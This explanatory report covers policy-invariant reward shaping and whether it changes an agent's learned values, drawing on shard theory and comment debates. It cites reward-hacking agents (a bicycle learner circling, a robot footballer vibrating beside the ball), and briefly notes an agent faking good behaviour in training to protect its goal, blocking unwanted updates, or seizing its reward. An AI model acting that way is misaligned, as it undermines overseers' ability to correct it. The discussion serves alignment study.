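# Whether policy-invariant reward shaping leaves an agent's learned values unchanged

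## What is policy-invariant reward shaping, and what does the theorem guarantee?

Policy-invariant reward shaping is a technique for speeding up reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A designer adds extra rewards to a task in a form that does not change the best way of behaving in it. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this guarantee in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Because the theorem is about optimal behaviour, it does not by itself establish whether the extra rewards change what a trained agent pursues, particularly in situations it never met in training.

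### States, rewards and returns

At each step, the learning program, or agent, is in some state, picks an action, moves to a new state, and receives a number called the reward. *Of Mice, Men, and Machines*, from the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, uses the example of a vacuum-cleaning robot. The state might be the robot's location and charge level, an action might be a heading, and the reward might be positive for a move toward its station and negative for a needless loop. The robot usually cannot tell exactly where an action will lead, because each possible next state has only a certain probability.

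The standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything the agent needs to choose the best action, so the agent doesn't need to remember how it got there.

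The agent's task is to collect reward over the long run. The return is the sum of rewards from a given step onward, with later rewards discounted by γ per step:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the third step contributes 0.81. Timing does not matter when γ = 1, but the sum then only makes sense if episodes end.

A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks an action in each state. For a given policy, V(s) is the expected, or average, return if the agent starts in state s and follows the policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in s and then follows the policy. The advantage of the action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. An optimal policy has the highest expected return attainable from every state. The agent does not know V and Q at first,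 so in many learning methods it keeps predictions of them, called value estimates, and corrects them as it gains experience.

"Value" here means a predicted sum of rewards. In the everyday sense, a person's values are what they pursue and keep pursuing when circumstances change. An agent's value estimate is only a prediction, and predicting something doesn't require wanting it, as when a weather forecaster predicts rain. This report uses "learned values" for the agent's equivalent of the everyday sense: what its decisions favour after training, including in situations it wasn't trained on. Shaping changes value estimates by an amount the theorem gives exactly, but whether it changes learned values is harder to determine.

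### Why designers add rewards

Wiewiora (2017), in the encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping*, notes that most problems have an obvious natural reward, such as a win or a loss in a game, or profit in finance. But these rewards can be sparse. A beginner at chess who is told only "you lost" after sixty moves learns very little about which move was the bad one. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the temporal credit assignment problem, which is working out how a total reward relates to the individual decisions that led to it. The problem also affects strong systems. AlphaZero reached superhuman play through self-play alone, but Boeckx and Neyt (2026), in *Integrating Potential-Based Reward Shaping into AlphaZero*, say that its dependence on rewards at the very end of the game limits how efficiently it learns.

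Animal trainers faced this problem long before programmers did. Laud describes how a trainer can teach an animal to press a lever faster by feeding it for approaching the lever, instead of waiting for it to hit the lever by accident. Parr (2024), in the course slides *Shaping*, gives the example of a dog learning to fetch slippers. As the dog improves, the trainer changes what earns a treat, from going into the closet to going near the slippers to picking them up. Parr doubts that anyone wants to do this by hand with a robot, so machine learning practitioners usually specify the extra rewards once and add them to the task's own.

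Shaping can go badly wrong. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an agent that had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a given place. At first, the agent was rewarded for driving toward the goal and not penalized for driving away. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on the theorem, Klassen (2016) quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's own report that the agent drove in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. It was approaching the goal on half of each circle, so it kept collecting the reward. (Parr gives a different cause, a bonus for staying upright that outgrows the reward for arriving.) Parr also describes a robot footballer that is rewarded for scoring, with a small added reward for getting to the ball. The robot learns to stand beside the ball and "vibrate",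 touching it again and again, and never tries to score.

Both learners worked correctly. Each found a loop that earned reward on every lap, and the reward function gave more reward for the loop than for the task. Ng and colleagues attribute such well-known "bugs" in shaping to extra rewards that did not have the right mathematical form.

### The theorem and its proof

The form is this. Choose a potential function Φ (phi), any function that assigns a number to each state. It helps to think of height on a map, with promising states higher up. On every move from a state s to a next state s′, add the shaping reward

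F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With γ = 1, this is the change in height. The agent gains reward when it climbs and loses reward when it descends. These changes cancel on any walk that ends where it began, so circling the start of the bicycle course would have earned no net shaping reward.

The theorem of Ng and colleagues holds that if the shaping reward has this form, every policy that is optimal under the shaped rewards is optimal under the original ones, and vice versa. The quickest proof follows a single episode. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out for episodes of finite length. Let the agent pass through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on to a final state s_N, collecting r₁, r₂, … along the way. Its shaped return is

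(r₁ + γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(r₂ + γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(r₃ + γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket meets −γΦ(s₁) from the second, once the γ in front has multiplied through. The γ²Φ(s₂) in the second bracket meets −γ²Φ(s₂) from the third. Every potential in the middle of the episode cancels in this way, like the sections of a telescope sliding into one another, and what remains is

shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀) + γᴺΦ(s_N).

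If the potential of the final state is zero, the last term disappears. In a task that never ends, the term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In either case, the agent's return is its original return minus the potential of its starting state. The agent can't change the amount subtracted, because the starting state is fixed before it acts.

This holds for every episode, so it also holds on average, for any policy, good or bad. Write V′ and Q′ for the expected returns under shaped rewards:

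V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Shaping lowers accurate estimates of a state's value, and of the value of each action in that state, by Φ(s). An action's advantage is its value minus the state's value, so Φ(s) cancels. The advantage of every action in every state, under every policy, is therefore unchanged, and so are the comparisons between actions in the same state.

Shaping preserves the ordering of all policies and the gaps in value between them, not just which policy is optimal. It subtracts the same Φ(s) from every policy's value at state s, so a policy that beats another by 0.2 from that state still beats it by 0.2 after shaping. Klassen notes that, as a result, a policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped task is also nearly optimal for the original.

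Klassen's slides give another proof, which uses the Bellman equation. In this equation, the optimal Q of an action equals its expected immediate reward plus γ times the optimal Q of the best action in the next state, and only the optimal Q satisfies it. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the original task's equation and rearranging shows that Q(s, a) − Φ(s) satisfies the shaped task's Bellman equation, so it must be the optimal Q there. Since Φ(s) is the same for all actions in s, subtracting it doesn't change which action is best.

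### A corridor

In a small example, an agent moves along a corridor of three squares, s0, s1 and s2, that leads to a goal. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and all other rewards are 0. In each square the agent can step forward, step back (at s0 it stays put) or quit, which ends the episode. The discount factor γ is 1, and the potential is 0 at s0, 1/3 at s1, 2/3 at s2, and 0 once the episode ends, whether at the goal or by quitting.

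| Move | Task reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 to s1 | 0 | 1/3 − 0 | 1/3 |
| s1 to s2 | 0 | 2/3 − 1/3 | 1/3 |
| s2 to goal | 1 | 0 − 2/3 | 1/3 |
| s1 back to s0 | 0 | 0 − 1/3 | −1/3 |
| quit at s2 | 0 | 0 − 2/3 | −2/3 |

Shaping changes the rewards for an agent that walks straight to the goal from 0, 0, 1 to 1/3, 1/3, 1/3. The total is still 1, as it must be with Φ(s0) = 0, but the agent now receives part of it before reaching the goal. If an episode ends at s2 without success, the final step gives a reward of −2/3, which cancels the 2/3 the agent collected on the way there and leaves a total of 0.

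Shaping shifts the value estimates as the theorem requires. For the policy that always steps forward, the expected returns from s0, s1 and s2 change from 1, 1 and 1 to 1, 2/3 and 1/3. At s2, shaping lowers the Q-value of stepping forward from 1 to 1/3 and that of quitting from 0 to −2/3, so the advantage of quitting is −1 both before and after.

If the bonus were instead a plain 1/3 for every forward step, with no penalty for stepping back, the straight walk would give a total reward of 2. But an agent that kept stepping from s0 to s1 and back would collect 1/3 on each round trip, and after seven trips it would have 7/3 without going past s1. With γ = 1 there is no limit to the reward it can collect, so no best policy exists. The bicycle example has the same problem. Under potential-based shaping, the round trip gives 1/3 and then −1/3, so the agent gains nothing from it.

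Designers in robotics still choose between two similar ways of shaping rewards. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts direct shaping, where the agent receives the evaluation Φ itself at each step, with the potential-based form, where it receives the improvement in Φ. Under direct shaping, an agent can keep collecting reward by staying in a state that Φ rates highly.

### Why no other form is safe in general

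Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward that does not come from a potential may lead to suboptimal policies unless one makes further assumptions about the task. Parr explains that for every such reward, there is some Markov decision process in which it changes the optimal policy. It need not change the optimal policy in the particular process being studied.

In the corridor, suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent gets a bonus of 0.01 for each forward step, with no potential behind it. Pacing between s0 and s1 forever is then worth about 0.05, and walking straight to the goal is worth more than 0.8, so the bonus does no harm. If the goal's reward is 0.01 instead of 1, the same bonus makes pacing worth more than the straight walk, which drops to about 0.035. Whether such a bonus is safe depends on rewards and transitions that a designer may not know in advance. A potential-based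 bonus is safe without that knowledge.

The original proof of the converse constructs a task in which a given bonus misleads the agent. Grześ reasonably objects that such counterexamples explain little, and he offers another derivation. He writes the problem of finding the best policy as a linear program whose unknowns are how often (with discounting) the agent takes each action in each state. Flow into each state must balance flow out. If the bonus is potential-based, these balance conditions cancel every term it adds that contains an unknown, leaving only a constant, which is minus the average potential of the starting states. Other bonuses generally leave terms with unknowns, which the optimiser can exploit, unless the bonus is tuned to that task's transition probabilities. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is also harmless in every task, which Ng and colleagues note was already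 known from utility theory.

### Choosing a potential

The theorem holds for any potential, including a useless one. A bad choice can slow learning and waste exploration, as Parr notes, but it doesn't change the optimal policy. The equation V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) suggests using the optimal expected return as Φ. The shaped task would then have an optimal expected return of zero in every state, and the agent would only have to look one step ahead to see which action is best. Nobody knows that function at the start, since finding it is most of the job, but a rough approximation may be enough.

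Ng and colleagues tried this out on grid worlds, and Klassen gives the set-up. The agent starts in one corner of an n × n grid and must reach the opposite corner. Each step costs 1, there is no discounting, and an attempt to move in a chosen direction succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise sends the agent in a random direction. From most squares an attempt to move toward the goal therefore makes about 0.8 squares of progress. That suggests the potential

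Φ₀(s) = −(distance to the goal in horizontal and vertical steps) / 0.8,

which on a 10 × 10 grid is −22.5 at the start, 18 steps from the goal. The experiments compared learning without shaping, with Φ₀, and with half of Φ₀.

Φ₀ adds a reward of 1.25 for each square of progress toward the goal. A sensible move makes 0.8 squares of progress on average, so its expected shaping reward is 1, which exactly cancels the step penalty of −1. A move in the wrong direction has an expected shaping reward of −1, for a total of −2. Without shaping, both moves receive −1, and the agent learns which was better only after it has reached the goal a number of times and updates to its value estimates have spread back from there.

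Another experiment had the agent pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Here the state must include which flags it has collected, since otherwise no function of the state could credit progress. With n for the number of subgoals reached (the goal itself counts as the fifth) and t for an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal, the potential was

Φ₀(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) × t.

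Each flag raises the potential by a fifth of t, and the 0.5 reflects the assumption that the agent is on average halfway to its next flag. Ng and colleagues also tested a more finely tuned estimate. Klassen concludes from these experiments that thinking in potentials helps designers find shaping functions that are useful in practice. That claim is modest, which is probably appropriate for experiments on two kinds of grid. Parr makes a stronger claim about the paper's influence, writing that after it "everybody changed how they do shaping".

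### The conditions

The cancellation in the proof is exact, and small departures break it.

The γ in the shaping reward must be the γ with which the agent discounts. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) require this in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, while Parr observes that in practice people sometimes leave the discount out. In the corridor, leaving it out can change which behaviour is best. With the potential tripled to 0, 1, 2 and 0, an agent discount of γ = 0.9, and a shaping reward of Φ(s′) − Φ(s), walking straight to the goal is worth 1 + 0.9 − 0.81 = 1.09. Stepping to s1 and then rocking between s1 and s2 forever is worth about 1.47, because the agent delays losing the potential it has gained and later losses are discounted more. With the correct γ in the formula, the straight walk is worth 0.81 and rocking is worth 0, just as in the unshaped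 corridor.

Terminal states need a potential of zero. Grześ gives an example in which an agent in a state of potential 0 can move to either of two endings. The first gives no reward and has potential 1000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10. The agent should choose the second, but its shaped rewards are 1000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, so the first looks better for any γ above 10/99. Grześ had earlier proposed dropping the shaping reward on the last step, but he retracts that here because the same imbalance can occur one step earlier. Setting Φ = 0 wherever an episode stops does work. If a time limit cuts an episode off in the middle of the task, the state where it stops counts as terminal for that episode and may keep its usual potential in others.

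Suppose that in the corridor, with the tripled potential and γ back at 1, quitting at s2 left the potential at 2 instead of setting it to zero. The agent would walk to s2 and quit with a total of 2, because reaching the goal yields only 1. Adding a constant c to every reward can cause the same problem. For γ < 1, this is potential-based shaping with the constant potential c/(γ − 1), so it doesn't change the optimal policy in an endless task. In a task that ends, it breaks the zero rule and gives the agent a reason to prolong the task if c is positive or to finish sooner if c is negative.

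Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved that the potential may change while the agent learns, which matters because designers often want to improve it as they go. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) gives the shaping reward in this case as γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s), where each subscript is the time at which the agent arrived in that state. The sum still telescopes if the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state has the same value as the one used when it entered, even if the potential has changed in between.

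A person advising a learning agent would often rather say "good move" or "bad move" than design a potential. In 2015 Anna Harutyunyan and co-workers proposed accepting such advice in any form and having the agent learn, alongside its main task, a potential whose differences reproduce the advice. They argued that the optimal policy would be safe if this learned potential started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan herself, later showed that this argument is mistaken. The learned potential depends on the action as well as the state, so the shaped Q differs from the original by Φₜ(s, a), which varies between actions and does not cancel when the agent compares them. Starting the potential at zero removes this difference only at the start of learning.

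They tested it on a two-by-two grid with γ = 0.3, a reward of 1 at the goal, and an adviser who rewarded every move away from the goal. The agent never settled on the optimal policy, even with much more exploration. When they added the current Φₜ(s, a) back before each choice, the agent recovered the right policy, but good advice then made learning slower than no advice at all. Their eventual solution leaves the reward function unchanged and uses the advice to bias the agent's choice of action directly, with a weight that falls to zero during training. Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy because the deduction is the same for all actions in a state, and a method can be called "potential-based" and resemble the formula without having that property.

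### The set of optimal policies and the policy that training finds

When all the conditions hold, the shaped and unshaped tasks have the same set of optimal policies, which can be large. In the corridor with γ = 1, delay does not reduce the return. Any policy that never quits and steps forward with nonzero probability in every square will eventually reach the goal, so its expected return is 1. Walking straight to the goal is therefore optimal, and so is moving back and forth for a hundred steps first. The theorem does not determine which of these policies a training run will produce.

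Which optimal policy the agent learns depends on which actions it happens to try, what rewards it receives, and how its parameters change in response. Designers add shaping rewards to alter this process. For some learning algorithms, shaping only amounts to starting from different estimates, but that result is not part of the 1999 theorem. Devlin and Kudenko describe a case with several agents learning at once, where it visibly matters which member of the set they learn. In this case, the counterpart of an optimal policy is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. They prove that potential-based shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged, but show by experiment that it can change which equilibrium the agents reach, because it changes what they explore.

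The rewards, the potential and the optimal policies are all defined on a fixed set of states with fixed transition probabilities, so the theorem's comparison of the two reward functions does not extend to behaviour outside the training task. Suppose two agents have learned the corridor, one with shaping and one without, and both walk straight to the goal. If someone then moves the goal to the other end, behind s0, one agent might turn round and head for it, while the other might keep walking in the old direction. Both policies were optimal in training, with the same return from every square, but the altered corridor is a different decision process.

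## Why would a shard-style account expect shaping to change an agent's values?

Two agents can learn equally good routes through the corridor and still behave differently once someone moves the goal. Alex Turner, a researcher in AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), gives a reason to expect this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that reward matters because of how it changes the agent during training, and that designers are wrong to read it as a statement of what the trained agent will want. If so, shaping could change what the agent comes to value, because it changes the rewards the agent learns from, and a theorem about which policy collects the most reward would not rule this out.

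### Rewards as updates

Turner has in mind agents whose policy is a neural network, a mass of adjustable numbers, or parameters, that together turn what the agent observes into a probability for each action. He asks readers to drop the word "reward", with its suggestion of pleasure, and to think of a "cognition-updater". Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press triggers a small change in the parameters that makes trash-collecting actions more likely in similar circumstances. Later the robot works out that the button causes these changes. Turner sees no reason why it should then seize the button, because its training has strengthened responses to trash and none to the button. (In 2025 he conceded that a language model might bring thoughts about reward with it from its earlier training on text, so that later training could strengthen them.)

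The essay is an early text of shard theory, a research programme Turner started with Quintin Pope. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, also from 2022, Turner defines a value as a decision influence, or shard. A shard is a learned part of an agent's computation that pushes its choices toward certain outcomes in certain contexts. For example, if a student values doing well at school, part of their decision-making will, in a range of situations, favour plans that lead to learning and good grades. Turner expects agents to end up with many such influences. The influences that training builds would determine an agent's learned values, including what it favours in places it has never seen.

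David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), describes how the influences might grow. A baby, moving roughly at random, gets a lollipop onto its tongue. The sugar sets off reward circuitry, which strengthens whatever the brain has been computing over perhaps the last thirty seconds. The next time a bright red disk comes into view, the baby is more likely to reach for it. If crying happens to bring a lollipop within reach, the circuitry strengthens the crying too, and the chain of behaviour extends backward from the reward. This rule is crude, so it also strengthens fidgets that had nothing to do with the lollipop, but these don't reliably lead to sugar and never build up much. Anything that the brain can represent and that reliably leads to sugar gains some influence over behaviour. Udell expects simple reinforcement learning agents to acquire many such stand-ins for reward in the same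 way. He also says that the whole research programme will probably not succeed, so this account is tentative.

Udell examines how an agent's learned values relate to its reinforcement schedule, meaning which situations come with reward. Any kind of shaping changes that schedule.

### Turner's two corrections

Turner has since narrowed the first essay twice, and both changes matter for shaping.

The original version claimed that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. Turner withdrew this as a general claim in November 2022, and the text now says that reward shapes the network by making certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. These claims differ because the training algorithm calculates which way to move each parameter to make the chosen action more probable, without singling out the computation that produced the action. The update may strengthen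 that computation, strengthen another path to the same action, or start a new one. So if an update makes an agent's step from s1 to s2 more likely, we cannot tell from the corrected account whether the network has moved toward "go to s2", "go to the goal" or "go right".

In September 2023 he added that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. A model-free agent does not plan with a model of how the world will respond. Policy-gradient training adjusts the policy directly, raising the probability of actions that turned out well. The essay does not address methods that learn a Q-value for each action and pick the highest, or that search ahead through possible futures.

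From the start, Turner contrasted this with algorithms that keep a table with a value estimate for every state and pass the estimates back from each state to its neighbours until they stop changing. Under the right conditions, such an algorithm must arrive at an optimal policy. Turner writes that it would send the agent across the world to take drugs if they were rewarding enough. People mostly avoid this because they never try most things, and he expects the same of any AI acting in the real world, since one that tried every action would soon destroy itself. An unchanged set of optimal policies is therefore strong evidence of what an agent will do in a small task that it explores exhaustively, but in a large task the agent may never learn an optimal policy.

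### What Turner says about shaping

In the first essay, Turner mentions shaping only in a footnote. He thinks most practitioners read a reward as a measure of how good a state or action is, and he names reward shaping as the most prominent counterexample to the idea that reward represents "terminal preferences", meaning things wanted for their own sake. For example, a designer who rewards a robot footballer for reaching the ball does not value reaching the ball in itself.

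Potential-based shaping is an awkward example for him, though. Its individual rewards misstate the worth of each step, but their sum over an episode ranks every policy exactly as the original rewards did. Someone who infers the designer's preferences from whole returns rather than single rewards can accept this kind of shaping, so the footnote is an objection only to the step-by-step reading.

Turner's second essay discusses shaping at more length, using the example of teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs. The trainer may first give the dog a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't value lifted paws, but the treat makes the dog more likely to lift them again, and standing on command develops from there. Turner compares reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. He also quotes Udell's similar point about raising children, that a parent may briefly encourage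 behaviour they would not want to see perfected in an adult.

Turner regards shaping as useful and offers the dog as a success, but he does not claim that the dog ends up caring about lifted paws. The dog's training also differs from the shaping in the theorem. To make the treats potential-based, the trainer would have to take one back each time the dog put its paws down.

Turner addresses policy-invariant shaping most directly in a dialogue in the same essay. An imagined opponent cites research on shaping reward while preserving the set of optimal policies, and a theorem of Turner's own about carrying such a set over from one discount rate to another. Turner answers that he would "toss it out", including his own theorem, because being able to reason precisely about optimality does not make it the right thing to reason about. He explains that he means giving up on outer alignment, the project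 of writing down an objective that captures what people want well enough for an AI to pursue it. He allows elsewhere in the dialogue that for chess, where the whole board is visible and the rules define a win exactly, it is fine to reward winning and let the algorithm work out the rest.

Turner appears never to have discussed potential-based shaping by name. The dialogue contains a one-sentence judgement about which results from several bodies of work help with alignment, but no argument that shaping changes what an agent values.

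### The argument in steps

Turner's and Udell's premises yield an argument about shaping, though neither writes it out. In the corridor with γ = 1, it would go as follows.

1. Shaping changes which moments carry reward. Each of the three forward steps now brings 1/3, where before only the last one brought anything.
2. The training algorithm turns rewards into updates, which make some actions more likely in some situations.
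3. Shaping therefore changes the updates. The agent gets an update for reaching s2 before it has ever found the goal.
4. Those updates build an influence aimed at what the agent had just achieved, so part of the network now pushes toward s2 as such.
5. Later training leaves this influence in place, because in the corridor the way to the goal runs through s2 and heading there costs nothing.
6. The influence also acts in new situations that resemble the old ones, including some where s2 leads nowhere. The agent has come to value a waypoint.

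The theorem contradicts none of these steps, since it compares complete policies within one task and doesn't describe what a network computes. But the third step is less secure than it looks, because whether different rewards produce different updates depends on the algorithm. For some algorithms, we can work out the answer exactly.

Step 4 has the least support. In its favour, Turner suggests that networks learn most easily by building on concepts they already have. Someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear may come to run from large furry animals generally. An agent that can already recognise s2 but has not yet seen the goal can attach an update only to s2. But one of Turner's own arguments counts against this step. Asked why a young agent would not learn to put trash away for the sake of reward, he replies that one might as well ask why it would not do so for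 the sake of the blue wall in the room. The same question applies to waypoints, because many descriptions fit the rewarded step and the account has no rule for choosing among them.

The evidence on step 5 is mixed. Turner suspects that early and middle training matter most for an agent's values, partly because a sufficiently capable AI could block later updates it did not want. Shaping has most of its effect early, when the agent rarely reaches the real reward, so on this view it acts when values are most open to influence. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, a sympathetic but critical summary of the programme, suggests instead that an agent that learns to plan for a few outcomes closely tied to reward might unlearn its earlier habits because they have become irrelevant or get in the way. Switching the shaping off after training would not by itself cause this unlearning. If every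 reward became zero, some algorithms would stop changing the parameters, and the agent would carry on as before.

### A strong and a weak version

This argument contains a strong claim, that a raw reward at a waypoint builds an influence on the agent's decisions toward seeking that waypoint, and a weaker one, only that anything that changes the training updates can change such influences.

We could test the strong version by training two agents, one with shaping and one without, in an environment where s2 has a distinctive red tile. We would then put each agent in a corridor with the goal at one end and a red tile at the other. The strong version predicts that the shaped agent will be drawn to the tile more than the unshaped one, and that a larger rise in potential at s2 will make the pull stronger.

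Such a pull can be invisible during training. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* describes, without endorsing, a picture in which each active influence adds points to the actions it favours, and the network gives each action a probability proportional to e raised to its total. Suppose one agent has an influence worth 2 points toward the goal and another worth 1 point toward red tiles, while a second agent has a single influence worth 3 points toward the goal. At s1 in the training corridor, both agents give 3 points to stepping forward. If the only alternative is stepping back, which gets 0 points, both step forward about 95% of the time. When the goal is on one side and a red tile is on the other, the second agent still goes for the goal about 95% of the time, but the first does so only about 73% of the time.

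Taken literally, however, the strong version has an odd consequence when the potential in the corridor is tripled (to 0, 1, 2 and 0). The agent then receives 1 for reaching s1, 1 for reaching s2 and 1 − 2 = −1 for entering the goal. If raw rewards built likes and dislikes directly, it would learn to dislike the goal, even though walking straight there is still optimal and quitting at s2 gives a reward of −2. A sensible learner has to judge the −1 against the alternatives, and the raw reward then no longer drives the update.

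Many policy-gradient systems do evaluate rewards this way, using a critic, the part of the system that estimates values. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* notes that training with a critic strengthens actions that lead to states with a higher estimate than the one the agent left, even if no reward arrives at that moment. For example, an unshaped corridor agent that steps forward half the time and quits half the time has an expected return of 1/2 from s2 and 1/4 from s1. Stepping from s1 to s2 earns no reward, but its advantage is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, so training with an accurate critic strengthens it.

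Training can therefore encourage an agent to visit waypoints even without shaping. Turner expects agents in general to "terminalize common instrumental values", meaning that they come to want for their own sake things that were at first only useful. This makes it harder to isolate the effect that the shard account predicts shaping will have. If a shaped agent chases red tiles, an unshaped one might have done the same, so only the difference between them counts as an effect of shaping.

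The weak version survives these objections, but it predicts much less. The agents should not differ if shaping leaves every update unchanged, and they may differ if it changes some, though the account does not specify in which direction. Shaping could even make an agent value the goal more, if the agent reached it sooner and so had less time to pick up unrelated habits. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* argues more generally that, for plain policy-gradient training, "shard" is a name for certain learned computations, and that it is hard to derive non-obvious, falsifiable predictions from a name. It also reports that Turner himself thinks it may have been a mistake to call shard theory a theory.

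### Would training weed the influence out?

In the comments under Turner's first essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objects that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the agent's parameters, selects for policies that obtain a lot of reward. He argues that an agent that understands its world well will tend to get more reward by choosing actions it expects to lead to reward than by trying to complete the task, so he expects training to favour the reward-seeking policy over time. He adds that the same argument applies to fragments of policies.

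Christiano's point bears on step 5, though he was not writing about shaping. If visiting s2 ever reduces the agent's return, training should tend to weaken the habit. Selection by return also favours the same policies in the shaped task as in the unshaped one. On this view, any quirks the extra rewards encouraged early on should fade.

In his essay, Turner replies to arguments from selection. Suppose an agent gets reward in training only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object. Selecting for reward then selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. In his answer to Christiano, Turner also doubts that gradient descent ever finds the policy with the highest possible reward. Both points support the waypoint argument. If every route to the goal passes through s2, selecting agents that reach the goal also selects agents that reach s2.

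Steven Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI, argues that no real agent explores perfectly, since perfect exploration would include dropping an anvil on its own head. Reward and task completion may coincide in the first few examples an agent meets, so it may end up wanting either or both. If it wants task completion rather than reward by the time it understands its own situation, it can avoid experiences that would teach it to want something else. Christiano finds this implausible unless reward and task completion match perfectly in practice, which he calls an extremely strong condition.

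Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, argues that Byrnes's story is plausible if reward and task diverge only in rare and drastic situations, such as an AI taking control of its own reward. Finnveden finds it much less plausible if small discrepancies occur constantly, because the agent can then always earn slightly more reward by attending to the reward itself. Byrnes agrees, other things being equal, but replies that regularization, a pressure in training that typically favours simpler solutions, could lead to a policy that earns slightly less.

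Finnveden's distinction also applies to waypoints. If some training layouts offered a shortcut past s2, an agent that always visited s2 would lose a little reward each time, and the updates would gradually weaken the habit. If s2 lies on every route, the updates don't weaken it. The waypoint argument is therefore strongest when the agent can't reach the goal in training without passing through the waypoint, but in that case nobody can tell from its training behaviour which of the two it is pursuing.

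### How much depends on shard theory

Evan Hubinger and Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), complained in the same comments that Turner was presenting a familiar point as new. According to Hubinger, the paper is extremely explicit that nobody knows how to make an agent actually optimize the reward function it was trained on. Van Merwijk adds that the paper's account of deception would make no sense otherwise. In that account, an agent with its own goal behaves well during training so that training will leave the goal alone, which presupposes that reward works by reinforcing what is already there. He considers it a matter of wording whether the reward function is then called an "objective".

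Turner replied that he kept meeting senior researchers who made the mistake in conversation, and Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, said he often explained the point too. Turner later reread an earlier essay, *Utility ≠ Reward*, and accepted that at least some people had understood the point. He also thought that most machine learning practitioners grasp it implicitly, judging by how they play around with reward shaping.

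If Hubinger and van Merwijk are right, the weak version doesn't depend on shard theory. Anyone who accepts that reward acts on an agent only through updates has reason to ask whether shaping changes what the agent learns to pursue. They can still reject Udell's further claim that agents come to seek nearly everything that reliably precedes reward. Any argument concluding that the agent values s2 depends on that claim, or something close to it.

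## When does shaping leave every learning update the same?

With some standard algorithms, shaping can change an agent's rewards without changing its learning updates. These algorithms compare each reward with a prediction or add it to the rewards that follow, and the shaping terms can cancel before they affect the agent's parameters. The argument that a shaped agent comes to value a waypoint assumes that different rewards produce different updates, which is false when the terms cancel completely. Two agents that make the same updates throughout training will also behave alike in places they have never seen, which the 1999 theorem does not guarantee.

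### Q-learning with a table

Q-learning keeps a table with one estimate, Q(s, a), for each action in each state. After every step, the agent works out how far the outcome differed from its estimate:

prediction error = reward + γ × (highest estimate in the next state) − Q(s, a)

It then adds a fixed fraction of this error to Q(s, a), so the estimate rises if the step turned out better than predicted and falls if it turned out worse.

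Wiewiora (2003) compared two learners of this kind in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. One receives shaping rewards as well as the task's own. The other receives only the task's rewards, but its estimates start higher by Φ(s) for every action in state s. He proved that, given the same experience, both learners change their tables by the same amounts at every step.

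The proof is by induction. Write Q for the shaped learner's estimates and U for the unshaped learner's. At the start, U(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Φ(s) by construction. Suppose this still holds after some number of steps, and both learners now take action a in state s, earn the task reward r and arrive in s′. The shaped learner's prediction error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a),

where "max" means the highest estimate among the actions in s′. The unshaped learner's error is

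r + γ max U(s′, ·) − U(s, a).

Now replace each U with the matching Q plus its potential. Every action in s′ has the same Φ(s′) added to it, so the highest estimate also rises by Φ(s′), and the unshaped error becomes

r + γ max Q(s′, ·) + γΦ(s′) − Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

These are the same five terms in a different order, so both learners change their estimates by the same amount. The gap between their estimates is still Φ(s), and the same reasoning applies to the next step.

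Suppose the corridor has γ = 1 and potentials of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, and each learner walks straight to the goal on its first attempt. The table lists their prediction errors and, for comparison, those of an unshaped learner whose estimates all start at 0.

| Step | Shaped, estimates start at 0 | Unshaped, estimates start at Φ | Unshaped, estimates start at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 to s1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
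| s1 to s2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| s2 to goal | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The learner whose initial estimates equal Φ gets no reward for reaching s1 or s2. Its estimate for stepping from s1 to s2 still rises, because that estimate started at 1/3 and its estimates at s2 were 2/3.

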